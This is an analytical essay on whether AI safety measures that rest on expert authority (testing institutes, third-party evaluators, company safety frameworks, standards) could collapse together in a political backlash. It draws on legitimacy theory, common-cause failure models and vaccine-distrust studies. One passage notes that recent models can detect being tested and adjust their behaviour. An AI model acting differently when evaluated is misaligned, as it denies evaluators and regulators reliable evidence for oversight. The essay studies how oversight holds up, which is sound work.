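# Could AI safety measures that rest on expert authority fail together in a political backlash?

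## Which AI safety measures depend on trust in experts

AI safety measures are the tests, rules and institutions that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Measures for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are new. The British government founded its testing body, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. The US Commerce Department runs a counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Large developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies on which test results trigger which safeguards. Nonprofits such as METR test models from outside the companies, and the European Union has passed a broad law, the AI Act.

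Few people can check for themselves whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Everyone else, including most of the legislators and executives who have to act on the answer, relies on specialists, who do not always agree. A measure is expert-legitimated when people accept it mainly because technical experts designed it, run it or vouch for it. People trust bridges and medicines in much the same way. A loss of trust in the experts could weaken several expert-legitimated measures at once, even if the risks had not changed.

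### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is people's acceptance that they ought to obey a rule or body, beyond fear of punishment or immediate self-interest. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) writes that people who share this acceptance feel obliged to comply with a policy even when it goes against their interests and they could easily avoid the penalties. A government without legitimacy would either get little done or have to police everyone. Scharpf (2009) adds in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity* that the need for legitimacy rises with the size of the sacrifice. An AI developer gives up little by letting outsiders publish a test report but a great deal by holding back a finished model for months because of it, so it needs a much better reason to accept the delay.

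*Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of legitimacy from a normative one. A body is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept its authority. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, and traced acceptance to long tradition, faith in particular rulers or trust in legality. In the normative sense, a legitimate body has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. A testing centre might therefore deserve deference for its careful work and not receive it. Forecasts about which safety measures will survive concern the descriptive sense, because a politician who wants to close a testing centre needs voters to distrust it, and whether it deserves the distrust matters much less. The normative sense is relevant to whether the closure was wrong.

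Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good technical work does not by itself make the public accept an AI system, and criticizes accounts of AI governance that treat safety audits and benchmark scores as a sign of public acceptance. Social media platforms greatly widened access to speech but still faced a crisis of trust, because people questioned the right of a handful of companies to set the rules. Abiri writes about the authority of AI systems and their owners, but the reasoning also applies to the people who test them, since a sound test result does not explain why those particular people should have a say.

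### Where expertise fits

Scharpf distinguishes two reasons why citizens of modern democracies accept decisions, which he calls input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy is government by the people, where citizens follow a decision because they made it, or because representatives they can vote out made it. A clear example is a law that an elected parliament passes after open debate. Output legitimacy is government for the people, where citizens follow a decision because it solves their problems. The usual example is an independent central bank. Nobody elects the people who run the European Central Bank, and the case for their independence is that they fulfil the bank's treaty mandate to keep prices stable.

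Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third term, throughput legitimacy, for the quality of the process between input and output. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, lists its criteria as efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to outside interests. Her main example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlargement, and strengthened a Eurosceptic complaint about democracy that had little to do with contracts. Schmidt concludes from such cases that good results and wide participation can each offset a lack of the other. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure damages both input and output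 legitimacy.

An expert body's legitimacy rests mainly on its output, because its staff claim to know how to get a result that citizens want and could not get by voting on it. It also rests partly on throughput, which is the competence and impartiality of its process, and hardly at all on input from citizens.

AI safety bodies are worse placed than central banks to show the public that they are doing their job. Inflation figures come out every month, so people can see roughly how well a central bank is performing. When an AI safety measure prevents a disaster, the public cannot see whether the disaster would have happened without it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six governance arrangements, finds a related gap between what AI testers and nuclear inspectors can verify. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges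 and measure isotopes. An AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

Because these bodies produce so little that the public can see, trust in them depends on the reputation of their staff and the openness of their methods. Secrecy therefore damages them more than it would damage a central bank. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a lawsuit against US agencies and criticism that they reveal very little about how they test frontier models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

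### Six kinds of measure

A crude test of how much a safety measure depends on trust in experts is to ask what would still oblige a developer to do anything if everyone stopped believing experts tomorrow.

| Measure | What it does | Expert judgment it needs | What would still bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing (UK AISI, CAISSI) | Tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release | Which abilities to test for, and what a result means | Very little where testing is voluntary, as in the UK |
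| Third-party evaluation (METR and others) | Checks a developer's claims from outside | How to design the test, and how much comfort to take from a pass | The contract with the developer, and any law that requires an audit |
| Safety frameworks | Tie safeguards to test results | Where to set a threshold, and whether a model has crossed it | The company's own decision, unless a law holds it to its published policy |
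| Standards and codes of practice | Turn broad duties into technical instructions | What counts as adequate testing, oversight or documentation | The underlying duty, without agreed instructions for meeting it |
| Scientific panels and reports | Tell governments what the evidence shows | All of it | Nothing, unless an official with power acts on the advice |
| Statutes (EU AI Act, California's SB 53) | Create legal duties | Which systems are risky, and whether a developer has complied | The duty, until legislators change it or officials stop enforcing it |

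UK AISI is the clearest case of a body with expertise but no legal powers. Ministers created it without legislation. Rost writes that, as of early 2026, it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release, and no rule obliges anyone to tell Parliament when a developer refuses early access. Politicians changed its mandate twice in 15 months, moving it from AI safety broadly towards national security and dropping bias and discrimination. If the institute lost political support altogether, its open-source testing software, Inspect, would survive, but nobody would have the standing to act on its findings. CAISI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

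Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as a new class of professionals to whom policymakers increasingly turn. It also says they audit systems on behalf of the companies that build them, which weakens the claim that they are independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work while doubts persist about the state of the science and the field's independence. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory,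 according to the version of the CalMatters story in News From The States. A mandate would require developers to submit to audits whatever they thought of the auditors, but deciding who is competent to carry out an audit would still take expert judgment.

Safety frameworks depend on experts in a different way, because the experts mostly work for the company. Developers define the risks, test for them and interpret the results. Rost cites a METR comparison that found substantial variation between these policies and no common threshold for a dangerous ability. Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, and outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification. A backlash against experts might leave such a framework unchanged, since a company may keep its thresholds out of conviction or fear of lawsuits. But the company would lose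 the outside audience whose disapproval made it embarrassing to abandon them.

Under the AI Act, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC translate aims such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications. Rost objects that their process lacks the legislation's democratic authorisation. Critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly complain that its drafting favoured industry over civil society. A politician who wants to discredit the standards or the code can fairly say that they present value judgments as technical matters.

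The AI Act has the strongest democratic authorisation in Rost's sample, but it leaves much of its content to experts. Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, standards supply the detail and a scientific panel advises. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the Act requires. If trust in the experts were lost, the Act would still be law and a court could enforce it, but much of the content that experts supply would be missing. California's SB 53 depends somewhat less on that trust. It requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, and recognising that something has gone wrong takes less expert judgment than forecasting that it might.

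The US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices, is a good example of combining expertise with legal power. Its reviewers are experts and its advisory committees meet in public, but it can also order a recall, which a manufacturer must obey even if it has no respect for the reviewers' judgement. This protection is only partial because the agency needs enough staff to use its powers, and cuts of about 15 percent to its workforce have raised doubts about its capacity to review new devices.

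Rost rates the legitimacy of the FDA's regime as adequate, that of UK AISI and the AI Act as strained, and that of the companies' voluntary commitments as failing. These are one analyst's judgments of normative legitimacy, meaning whether those bound by a decision could reasonably accept the reasons for it, and they don't predict what the public will tolerate.

### Collapse and backlash

A measure collapses when it loses its practical force for reasons other than new evidence about the risk. Legislators may repeal it or cut its funding, officials may keep its name but use it for other purposes, or everyone may ignore it. If a government dropped a test for bioweapons ability because researchers had shown that it measured nothing useful, that would not count as a collapse. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because people who want to remove a measure nearly always say that the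 risk was exaggerated, and sometimes they are right. A reasonable check is whether anything new about the risk came to light before the decision, and whether the decision-makers relied on it.

Political backlash is an organised effort by politicians, movements or interest groups to discredit or remove a measure or the people behind it. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, use the term more narrowly, for efforts that aim to restore an earlier state of affairs, have extraordinary goals and tactics, and reach mainstream public debate. Their definition would exclude routine lobbying against an audit rule. The wider definition suits AI better, because a quiet, well-funded campaign could close a three-year-old institute without most voters hearing of it. Backlash can also fail, and a measure can collapse from neglect with no campaign against it.

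### When a rollback is a correction

Some rollbacks may be democracy working as it should. Scharpf notes that independent central banks and regulators usually owe their independence to ordinary legislation, which can also revoke it if their policies stay in conflict with what political majorities care about. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, also argue against treating backlash as regressive by definition.

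*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites Daniel Viehoff for the view that knowing more than other people does not confer a right to rule them, which one can accept without doubting the knowledge itself. It also cites Hélène Landemore, who argues that a diverse group deliberating together outperforms individual experts. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) criticises "expertocracy" in AI, meaning that technical experts decide and everyone else is consulted only symbolically. The paper asserts this more than it demonstrates it, but the safety frameworks do fit the description.

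Scharpf (1998) warns in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that governments which rely on specialised knowledge drift into arguing, paternalistically, that the world is dangerous, officials are doing their best, and public control would only make a hard job harder. Scharpf was writing about international economic constraints, but a safety body that told its critics they could not understand the tests would be making the same argument.

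The best defense of the experts draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgment. People can assess this from the authority's record, without understanding its reasoning. Nearly everyone already has reason to avoid an AI-assisted catastrophe, so a competent tester could meet this standard. But the testing bodies are only a few years old and their results are mostly invisible, so they do not yet have the record to prove that they meet it.

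So the objection is partly right, and "collapse" should describe the loss of a safeguard without judging it. A legislature that hears the testers, debates in the open and votes to abolish a testing regime has acted legitimately, even if unwisely. But the vote doesn't make the models any less dangerous, so anyone planning safeguards has to prepare for lawful rollbacks as well as sabotage.

The defence also covers only the measures that voters or their representatives actually judged. Suppose a scandal at one evaluator leads officials to ignore the government's own tests, a standards committee to lose its funding and a developer to drop its thresholds. The public may have had good reason to be angry with the evaluator, but it never considered the other measures, so their collapse would not be a democratic correction.

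A country that loses one of six safeguards for reasons specific to that safeguard is still fairly well protected. But if distrust of experts can weaken several at once, the six offer less protection than their number suggests. In a joint failure, measures with little behind them except expert reputation, such as voluntary testing and advisory panels, would weaken at around the same time, including some that nobody had attacked, while statutory duties would last longer. If failures are instead scattered over the years, each with its own local cause, the fear of a common collapse is overdone.

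## Theory: how measures that look separate can fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards that were meant to back each other up. A factory may keep two emergency generators in case one fails, but if both are in the same basement, one flood will stop them both. Safety assessments of nuclear plants have found that common causes are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable. A political backlash against experts could likewise disable several AI safety measures at once if they all rest on expert authority.

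### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a shared cause, which disables every component at once. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each of n components fails with probability Q, the chance that they all fail is roughly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

If a pump fails on one occasion in 100, two independent pumps would both fail on one occasion in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, such as a flood, both would fail on about 11 occasions in 10,000. A third pump would cut the independent figure to one in a million, but with the shared cause it would stay at about one in 1,000, because the flood would disable the third pump too. An engineer would then gain more from using a different kind of pump, or putting one in a different room,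 than from adding another copy.

Shared training, like a shared physical cause, can make separate measures fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI-written software, recounts an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson on programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training had similar difficulties. Evaluators who trained together could miss the same dangerous ability in a model for the same reason, although that would be a technical failure, not a loss of trust.

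The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered protection for general-purpose AI, known as defence in depth or the Swiss cheese model. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up, so the layers' value depends on how often they do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if their failures were independent, but with probability 0.1 if they were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten would add no protection.

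Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. One of these conditions is social: developers may be unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices safety requires. The analysis covers only training and design methods, not evaluations or governance, where political causes would matter most.

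### A backlash as a common shock

The beta-factor model is too blunt for politics. A backlash rarely removes everything it touches, and measures also collapse in quiet years for reasons of their own. A common-shock model allows for both. Each year brings a backlash with probability b. In a backlash year each measure collapses with probability s, and in a calm year with a lower probability q. Within either kind of year the measures are independent of one another, so all the correlation comes from the backlash:

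Chance that one given measure collapses = bs + (1 − b)q

Chance that all n collapse = bs^n + (1 − b)q^n

Suppose a country has five measures, each with a 20 percent chance of collapsing in any year. If they are independent, the chance that all five collapse in the same year is 0.2^5, or 0.032 percent, which is about once in 3,000 years. Now suppose that a backlash has a 15 percent chance of occurring each year, about once in seven years, and that each measure has an 80 percent chance of collapsing when it does. Each measure's overall chance of collapse stays at 20 percent if its chance in years without a backlash is 9.4 percent. The chance that all five collapse in the same year is then about 4.9 percent, or once in 20 years. That is roughly 150 times the independent figure, although each measure is as likely to collapse as before and the expected number of collapses is still one a year.

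Next, the country replaces two of the five with measures that the backlash does not affect. Each replacement has the same 20 percent chance of collapse as the measure it replaced, but its collapse is independent of everything else. The chance of losing all five falls to about 0.003.

| Five measures, each with a 20% yearly chance of collapse | None collapses | Four or five collapse | All five collapse |
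|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 33% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| A backlash can reach all five | 52% | 11% | 4.9% |
| A backlash can reach three, and two are independent | 41% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a backlash against AI safety comes or what share of measures it brings down. The chance of losing all five measures depends much more on the severity of a backlash than on its frequency. Halving the frequency roughly halves that chance, to 0.025. Lowering the probability that a backlash brings down each measure from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the chance by a factor of ten, to about 0.005, because that probability is raised to the fifth power. Even that is 15 times the figure for independent failures. Evidence from other fields is therefore most useful when it shows what share of the exposed measures failed in a single episode.

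The table also implies that a safeguard's record can mislead. Correlated failures tend to happen in the same years, which leaves more years with no failures. With these inputs, a new set of institutions would have a 61 percent chance of facing no backlash in its first three years, and would look sturdier in that time than a set of independent measures with a far lower risk of joint collapse.

### Failures that spread from one measure to the next

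A common shock strikes everything from outside at the same time. Measures might also fail in sequence, because the loss of one puts more strain on the rest. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, borrows a description of this from the study of metal fatigue and applies it to public trust in science. If damage has destroyed a fraction ω of a beam's cross-section, the remaining metal carries a stress of

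σ / (1 − ω)

where σ is the stress on an intact beam. A beam that has lost half its cross-section carries twice the stress, which makes the cracks grow faster, until the bridge falls under perfectly ordinary traffic. Corrosion and overload speed each other up, since both weaken the metal that has to carry the load. Sobkowicz sees similar loops in research, where a loss of public trust can lead to funding cuts, which leave less money for checking results, which lets through more of the bad work that costs trust.

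*Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026) similarly treats democratic institutions' risk of failure as depending on both their present condition and where they and their neighbours are heading. In AI safety, if a government testing centre closed, the nonprofit evaluators would probably have more work, more hostile attention and no official body to confirm their findings.

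This is still an analogy, and Sobkowicz concedes that the data are too fragmentary to show whether science is approaching a tipping point. But it does suggest watching when each measure weakens. After a common shock, measures should weaken at about the same time, whether or not they interact. If failure spreads from one measure to another, those that work most closely with the first to fail should weaken next, and there may be time to support them.

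### What could link the measures

Neither model explains why a backlash would reach several measures at once. Six links seem plausible, and each would show up in different evidence.

Shared staff is the easiest link to check, because board lists and career histories show the overlaps. AI evaluation is a small field, and a scandal about one person may embarrass every organisation that employed or consulted them. For example, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that a METR board member and former chief operating officer had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce, which, like METR, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. An overlap shows only that damage could spread. There would be evidence that it does if, after an attack on one person, organisations with ties to that person lost contracts or access while similar organisations without such ties did not.

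Evaluators that share a donor can fail together even when nobody's reputation has changed. If the donor retreats under political pressure, they all have to cut back. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and expected to give $350 million, so Coefficient Giving's relative lead may be shrinking. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that the number of grantmakers matters less than how far grantees rely on the largest. By that standard, the most useful figure would be the share of each evaluator's income that comes from its biggest donor. Simultaneous cuts at organisations that nobody had criticised would be evidence of this kind of failure.

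Measures may also rely on the same data. A government centre, an outside evaluator and a company's own safety framework could all cite one test of whether a model can help to make a weapon. Anyone can trace the overlap through the citations in published reports. If researchers showed that the test was faulty, and officials also rejected findings that had never depended on it, that would be the sign of joint failure.

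A legal trigger is a provision that switches several duties on or off together. US law requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines that a single advisory committee, ACIP, recommends. An AI law could similarly tie audits, incident reports and security rules to one definition of a frontier model, and a court or legislature that narrowed the definition would shrink all three without debating any of them. A lawyer can find this link in advance by counting the duties that refer to the same clause or official finding. After a failure, the sign of the link would be that the duties lapsed on the same day.

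A political patron is the minister, department or party that set up a measure and protects it. Patrons lose elections and change their minds, and a hostile successor can act fast, as when the US health secretary dismissed every member of ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee, in 2025. One could detect this link by comparing similar measures under different patrons. If a change of government weakens the federal testing body within months while a state law or a foreign institute with the same methods and critics carries on, the patron was probably the cause. This is the only shock that planners can anticipate, because elections come at known dates.

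The last link is a shared public label, which requires no material connection between the organisations. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) cite research by Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, who found that after scandals at one firm, business partners also withdrew from similar firms that were not involved. A later paper, *How Inductive and Deductive Generalization Shape the Guilt-by-Association Phenomenon Among Firms*, distinguishes two ways people extend the blame. They may see the organisations as alike, or they may have a theory about what caused the misconduct and expect the same cause to operate elsewhere. Bak-Coleman draws on both in criticising the evaluators, remarking on how similar their websites look and how many of them grew on money from effective altruism. An evaluator might reduce the resemblance with a new name and website, but only different funding would address the concern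 about a common cause.

Opponents can also create a label that groups organisations together. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) groups AI evaluators with researchers of online disinformation. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The best evidence that a label does harm by itself would be that an organisation with no staff, donors or patron in common with the original target loses support once critics apply the label to it. Organisations that have such ties but escaped the label would also have to fare better.

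In practice the links will overlap, because people accept a label more readily when the measures it covers really do share staff and donors. The links probably also differ in strength. A patron or a legal trigger can remove nearly every measure that depends on it in a day. A label can affect measures across sectors and even countries, but it works mostly by persuading people, and not everyone will be persuaded. Because joint collapse depends so heavily on severity, a few measures under one minister may be more likely to fail together than a larger number that share only a bad name.

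### Where the model breaks down

The worked example assumes that the five measures are substitutes, so the country is protected as long as one survives. Often they are links in a chain. An evaluator finds a dangerous ability, the company's framework calls for a safeguard, the company applies it, and a regulator checks that it did. If protection needs every link, it fails when any one breaks. With the same inputs, the chance of that is 67 percent a year for independent measures and 48 percent for measures exposed to the same backlash. Correlation now helps, because it concentrates the failures in fewer years. Replacing two of the five with independent measures raises the chance from 48 to 59 percent. A government that wants to diversify its safeguards therefore has to ask whether a new measure could protect the country alone if the others failed, because one that couldn't would only add another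 possible point of failure.

Unlike a flood, attackers also choose their targets. Sobkowicz calls an adversary who adapts the most important difference between trust in science and a physical structure. In a chain, a sensible opponent attacks the weakest link. Against substitutes, the opponent has to bring down all of them and will look for whatever they have in common. So measures that a backlash spares at first may be attacked later. If opponents adapt until a backlash brings down each of the two replacement measures with probability 0.4, the chance of losing all five measures rises from 0.003 to 0.012, even if each measure's total yearly chance of failure stays at 20 percent.

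Standard rules can also help opponents inside government. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models an administration that inherits its predecessor's procedures for reviewing the government's own use of AI. Clear, standard rules make blatant abuse easy to spot, but they also let a successor acting in bad faith learn exactly what will pass review. Once the rules have deterred blatant abuse, more standardisation can raise the risk. The paper is about public administration, but frontier AI rules built to one template could have the same weakness, because an official who found a way around one would know the way around them all.

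The example counts only collapses within a single year, which assumes that every measure recovers by the start of the next. Institutions usually take longer to repair than to wreck. If a collapsed measure needs four years on average to recover, then each of the five is out of action 44 percent of the time, and all five are down together 1.7 percent of the time, even with no backlash and no correlation between the collapses. So an observer who finds several measures out of action in the same year can't conclude that they fell together without checking when each one collapsed.

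Distrust may also spread less widely than a single shock implies. Sobkowicz cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists, and argues that people mostly lose trust on particular topics, such as vaccines or the climate. If so, anger about vaccines is less likely to bring down AI testing. But a scandal at one AI evaluator could still damage trust in another, since most of the public sees them as the same topic.

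Finally, an attack may rally supporters. Donors may give more to a body under threat, and legislators who had never heard of it may write its powers into law. Some failures would then be negatively correlated, because the attack that brought down one measure would make another safer. Suppose a backlash brings down three of the five measures as before, but cuts the chance of collapse for the other two to 0.05, while each measure's overall chance of collapse in a year stays at 20 percent. The probability that all five collapse is then about 0.0002, lower than if they were independent.

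An attack on one measure can rally support for others only if the defenders are people whom the attack has not discredited, such as judges, opposition legislators or voters with a stake in the outcome. If the same few experts and donors have to defend every measure, a broad attack will leave them with less time and money for each one. Rallying is so far only a theoretical possibility. It would be supported by a case in which people gave a measure money, votes or legal protection soon after an attack on a different one, and cited that attack as their reason.

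## Natural experiments: when distrust of one vaccine spreads to others

The common-shock model requires an estimate of how much one episode of distrust damages measures that had no part in causing it. Nobody has that estimate for AI, but researchers have measured something close to it for vaccines. Parents accept or refuse each vaccine separately, health surveys record their choices, and occasionally a scandal hits a single vaccine or group of doctors. If trust in other vaccines or doctors then changes too, that is a trust spillover.

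A fall in vaccination after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal caused it, because vaccination might have fallen anyway. So economists look for natural experiments, events that affect some people much more than others. The less affected people show roughly what would have happened without the event.

### Pakistan after the CIA's fake vaccination campaign

In the spring of 2011 the CIA wanted DNA from children in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living there. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, who sent health workers to vaccinate local children against hepatitis B without telling the workers why. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July *The Guardian* exposed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a vaccination campaign that really had been a cover for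 spying, and they stepped up their propaganda.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the exposure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties at the 2008 election. Parents in strongly Islamist districts were probably likelier to hear the Taliban's claims and to believe them. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

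effect = (change in high-support districts) − (change in low-support districts)

Anything that altered vaccination equally across the country, such as economic growth, cancels out. The data came from a household survey with records for 18,795 young children. A vaccine counted only if the interviewer saw it recorded on the child's vaccination card.

For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, first-dose coverage fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and by 5.4 points for both measles and the combined diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine (DPT). Average coverage was 28 to 45 percent, so these are relative falls of 12 to 20 percent. The ruse had used a hepatitis B vaccine, so all three falls are spillovers. Distrust also spread to doctors, as parents of sick children in strongly Islamist districts became less likely to consult formal medical workers and turned more to spiritualists,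 homeopaths and chemists. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation, nearly as much as the average of 0.9.

A vaccine shortage doesn't seem to be the reason, since official records show that the number of vaccination drives changed similarly across districts. The study's main weakness is that it cannot fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that followed. Vaccination fell most where people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources, although mainstream outlets had covered the ruse widely. This suggests that the propaganda contributed to the decline, but the survey of news habits was done in 2013, after the scandal, which may have changed those habits. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann add in a plain-language summary that vaccination rates stayed stable where Islamist support was low, so the news alone seems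 to have done little harm.

### The MMR scare in Britain and the United States

In February 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper on twelve children with developmental and bowel disorders. The parents of eight blamed the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), and the lead author, Andrew Wakefield, recommended separate vaccines until further research had ruled out a link. By 2003 many studies had looked for a link between MMR and autism and found none, but British uptake of the vaccine had meanwhile dropped by more than ten percentage points.

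*Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2008) compared vaccination rates between 1997 and 2005 across 95 health authority areas whose residents differed in education. From 1998 to 2003, MMR uptake fell by about ten percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education past 18 than among other parents. The better-educated parents also cut back, relative to the rest, on childhood vaccines that nobody had questioned, a result the paper calls "somewhat puzzling". This evidence is limited because area averages show that uptake fell in well-educated areas but not which families refused. A survey of individual children born from September 2000 did confirm the education gap for MMR itself.

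*Information, education, and health behaviors* (Chang, 2018) compared uptake of MMR with that of other vaccines in the United States and found a similar pattern, though the fall was much smaller. An earlier version of the study used a national survey covering 1995 to 2006. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Vaccinations of U.S. Children Declined after Publication of Now-Refuted Autism Risk* (2012), it estimated that MMR uptake fell by about two percentage points in 1999 and 2000, with spillovers to polio vaccine and, to a lesser degree, DPT.

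Chang's method probably understates the fall in MMR uptake, because uptake of the comparison vaccines fell too. Distrust of MMR may not explain all of the fall in those other vaccines. A parent who skips an MMR appointment also misses any other vaccines due that day. In July 1999, American health authorities also called for manufacturers to phase out a mercury-based preservative in childhood vaccines, which gave parents a separate reason to worry.

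Speers and Lewis (2004) noted that many British parents who refused MMR still chose other childhood vaccinations. Infection Control Today describes an American study in which nearly one child in 50 missed MMR in the two years after Wakefield's paper despite being up to date with other vaccines. That count leaves out families who refused several vaccines, so it can't measure whether distrust of MMR spread to others, but the parents of the children counted had evidently not lost faith in vaccination as a whole.

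### The Philippines after the dengue vaccine scare

In November 2017 Sanofi announced that its new dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could make a later infection more severe in people who had never had dengue. The Philippines had already given it to nearly 850,000 children. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines in general are important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 to 21 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective fell from 82 to 22 percent. The 2018 survey had 1,500 respondents, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

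These falls are far larger than the ones in Pakistan or Britain, but the study design behind them is much weaker. It has no comparison group, and the Philippines changed its government in the three years between the surveys. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, which covers 149 countries, found that confidence also fell steeply in Indonesia over the same period, so such a fall could happen without the Philippine scandal. The measure also counts a move from strongly agreeing to agreeing as a loss of confidence.

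Behaviour changed too, though by less than opinion. In February 2018 a Philippine health official said that immunisation had declined and that only 60 percent of children were getting their scheduled vaccines, against a target of around 85 percent (Santos, 2018, *Dengue vaccine panic in Philippines*). The size of the drop is uncertain because 85 percent was the target, not the earlier vaccination rate. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* links the decline to later outbreaks of measles and polio.

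Unlike the MMR scare, the Dengvaxia scare began with a real risk. The announcement gave parents new evidence about the safety of Dengvaxia, but not of measles vaccine.

### Distrust of doctors and scientists

For 40 years, researchers in the US government's Tuskegee study watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis and left them untreated, even after an effective treatment existed. The public learned of it in 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the disclosure, at varying distances from the victims. In a 2016 draft, they had reported that the disclosure was associated with more medical mistrust, fewer visits to doctors and higher mortality among Black men. They estimated that life expectancy for Black men at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, about 35 percent of the 1980 gap between Black and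 white men.

The mortality estimate is disputed. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a critique in an economics journal, re-examined the data and found no credible evidence that the disclosure raised mortality. It attributes the earlier estimate to unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. The critique accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust, so the case that distrust spread to doctors in general is stronger than the case that the disclosure caused deaths.

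Epidemics offer a test of trust in scientists that doesn't depend on a scandal. *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2020) combined a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. People who had lived through an epidemic when young viewed science itself no less favorably, but they had less trust in scientists and in the benefits of their work. The decline came from people with little training in science, and it was associated with more negative views of vaccines and lower rates of child vaccination. The study compares age groups in different countries, all interviewed in one year, so a government's bad handling of the epidemic, or another event in the same years, could account for part of the difference.

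### COVID-19 vaccines and routine childhood vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccines should have been the largest test, but the pandemic reached everyone at about the same time, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Closed clinics and missed appointments also lowered vaccination rates for reasons unrelated to trust. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results on whether distrust spread to other vaccines.

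The study with the cleanest design is *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements*, a preregistered experiment published in 2025. Participants saw messages in favour of flu vaccination, some of which also mentioned COVID-19 vaccines. The mention had little effect on attitudes to the flu vaccine, which depended mostly on whether people had already had a flu vaccine. But a reminder in a survey is a much milder shock than a scandal, and most people had made up their minds about COVID-19 vaccines by then.

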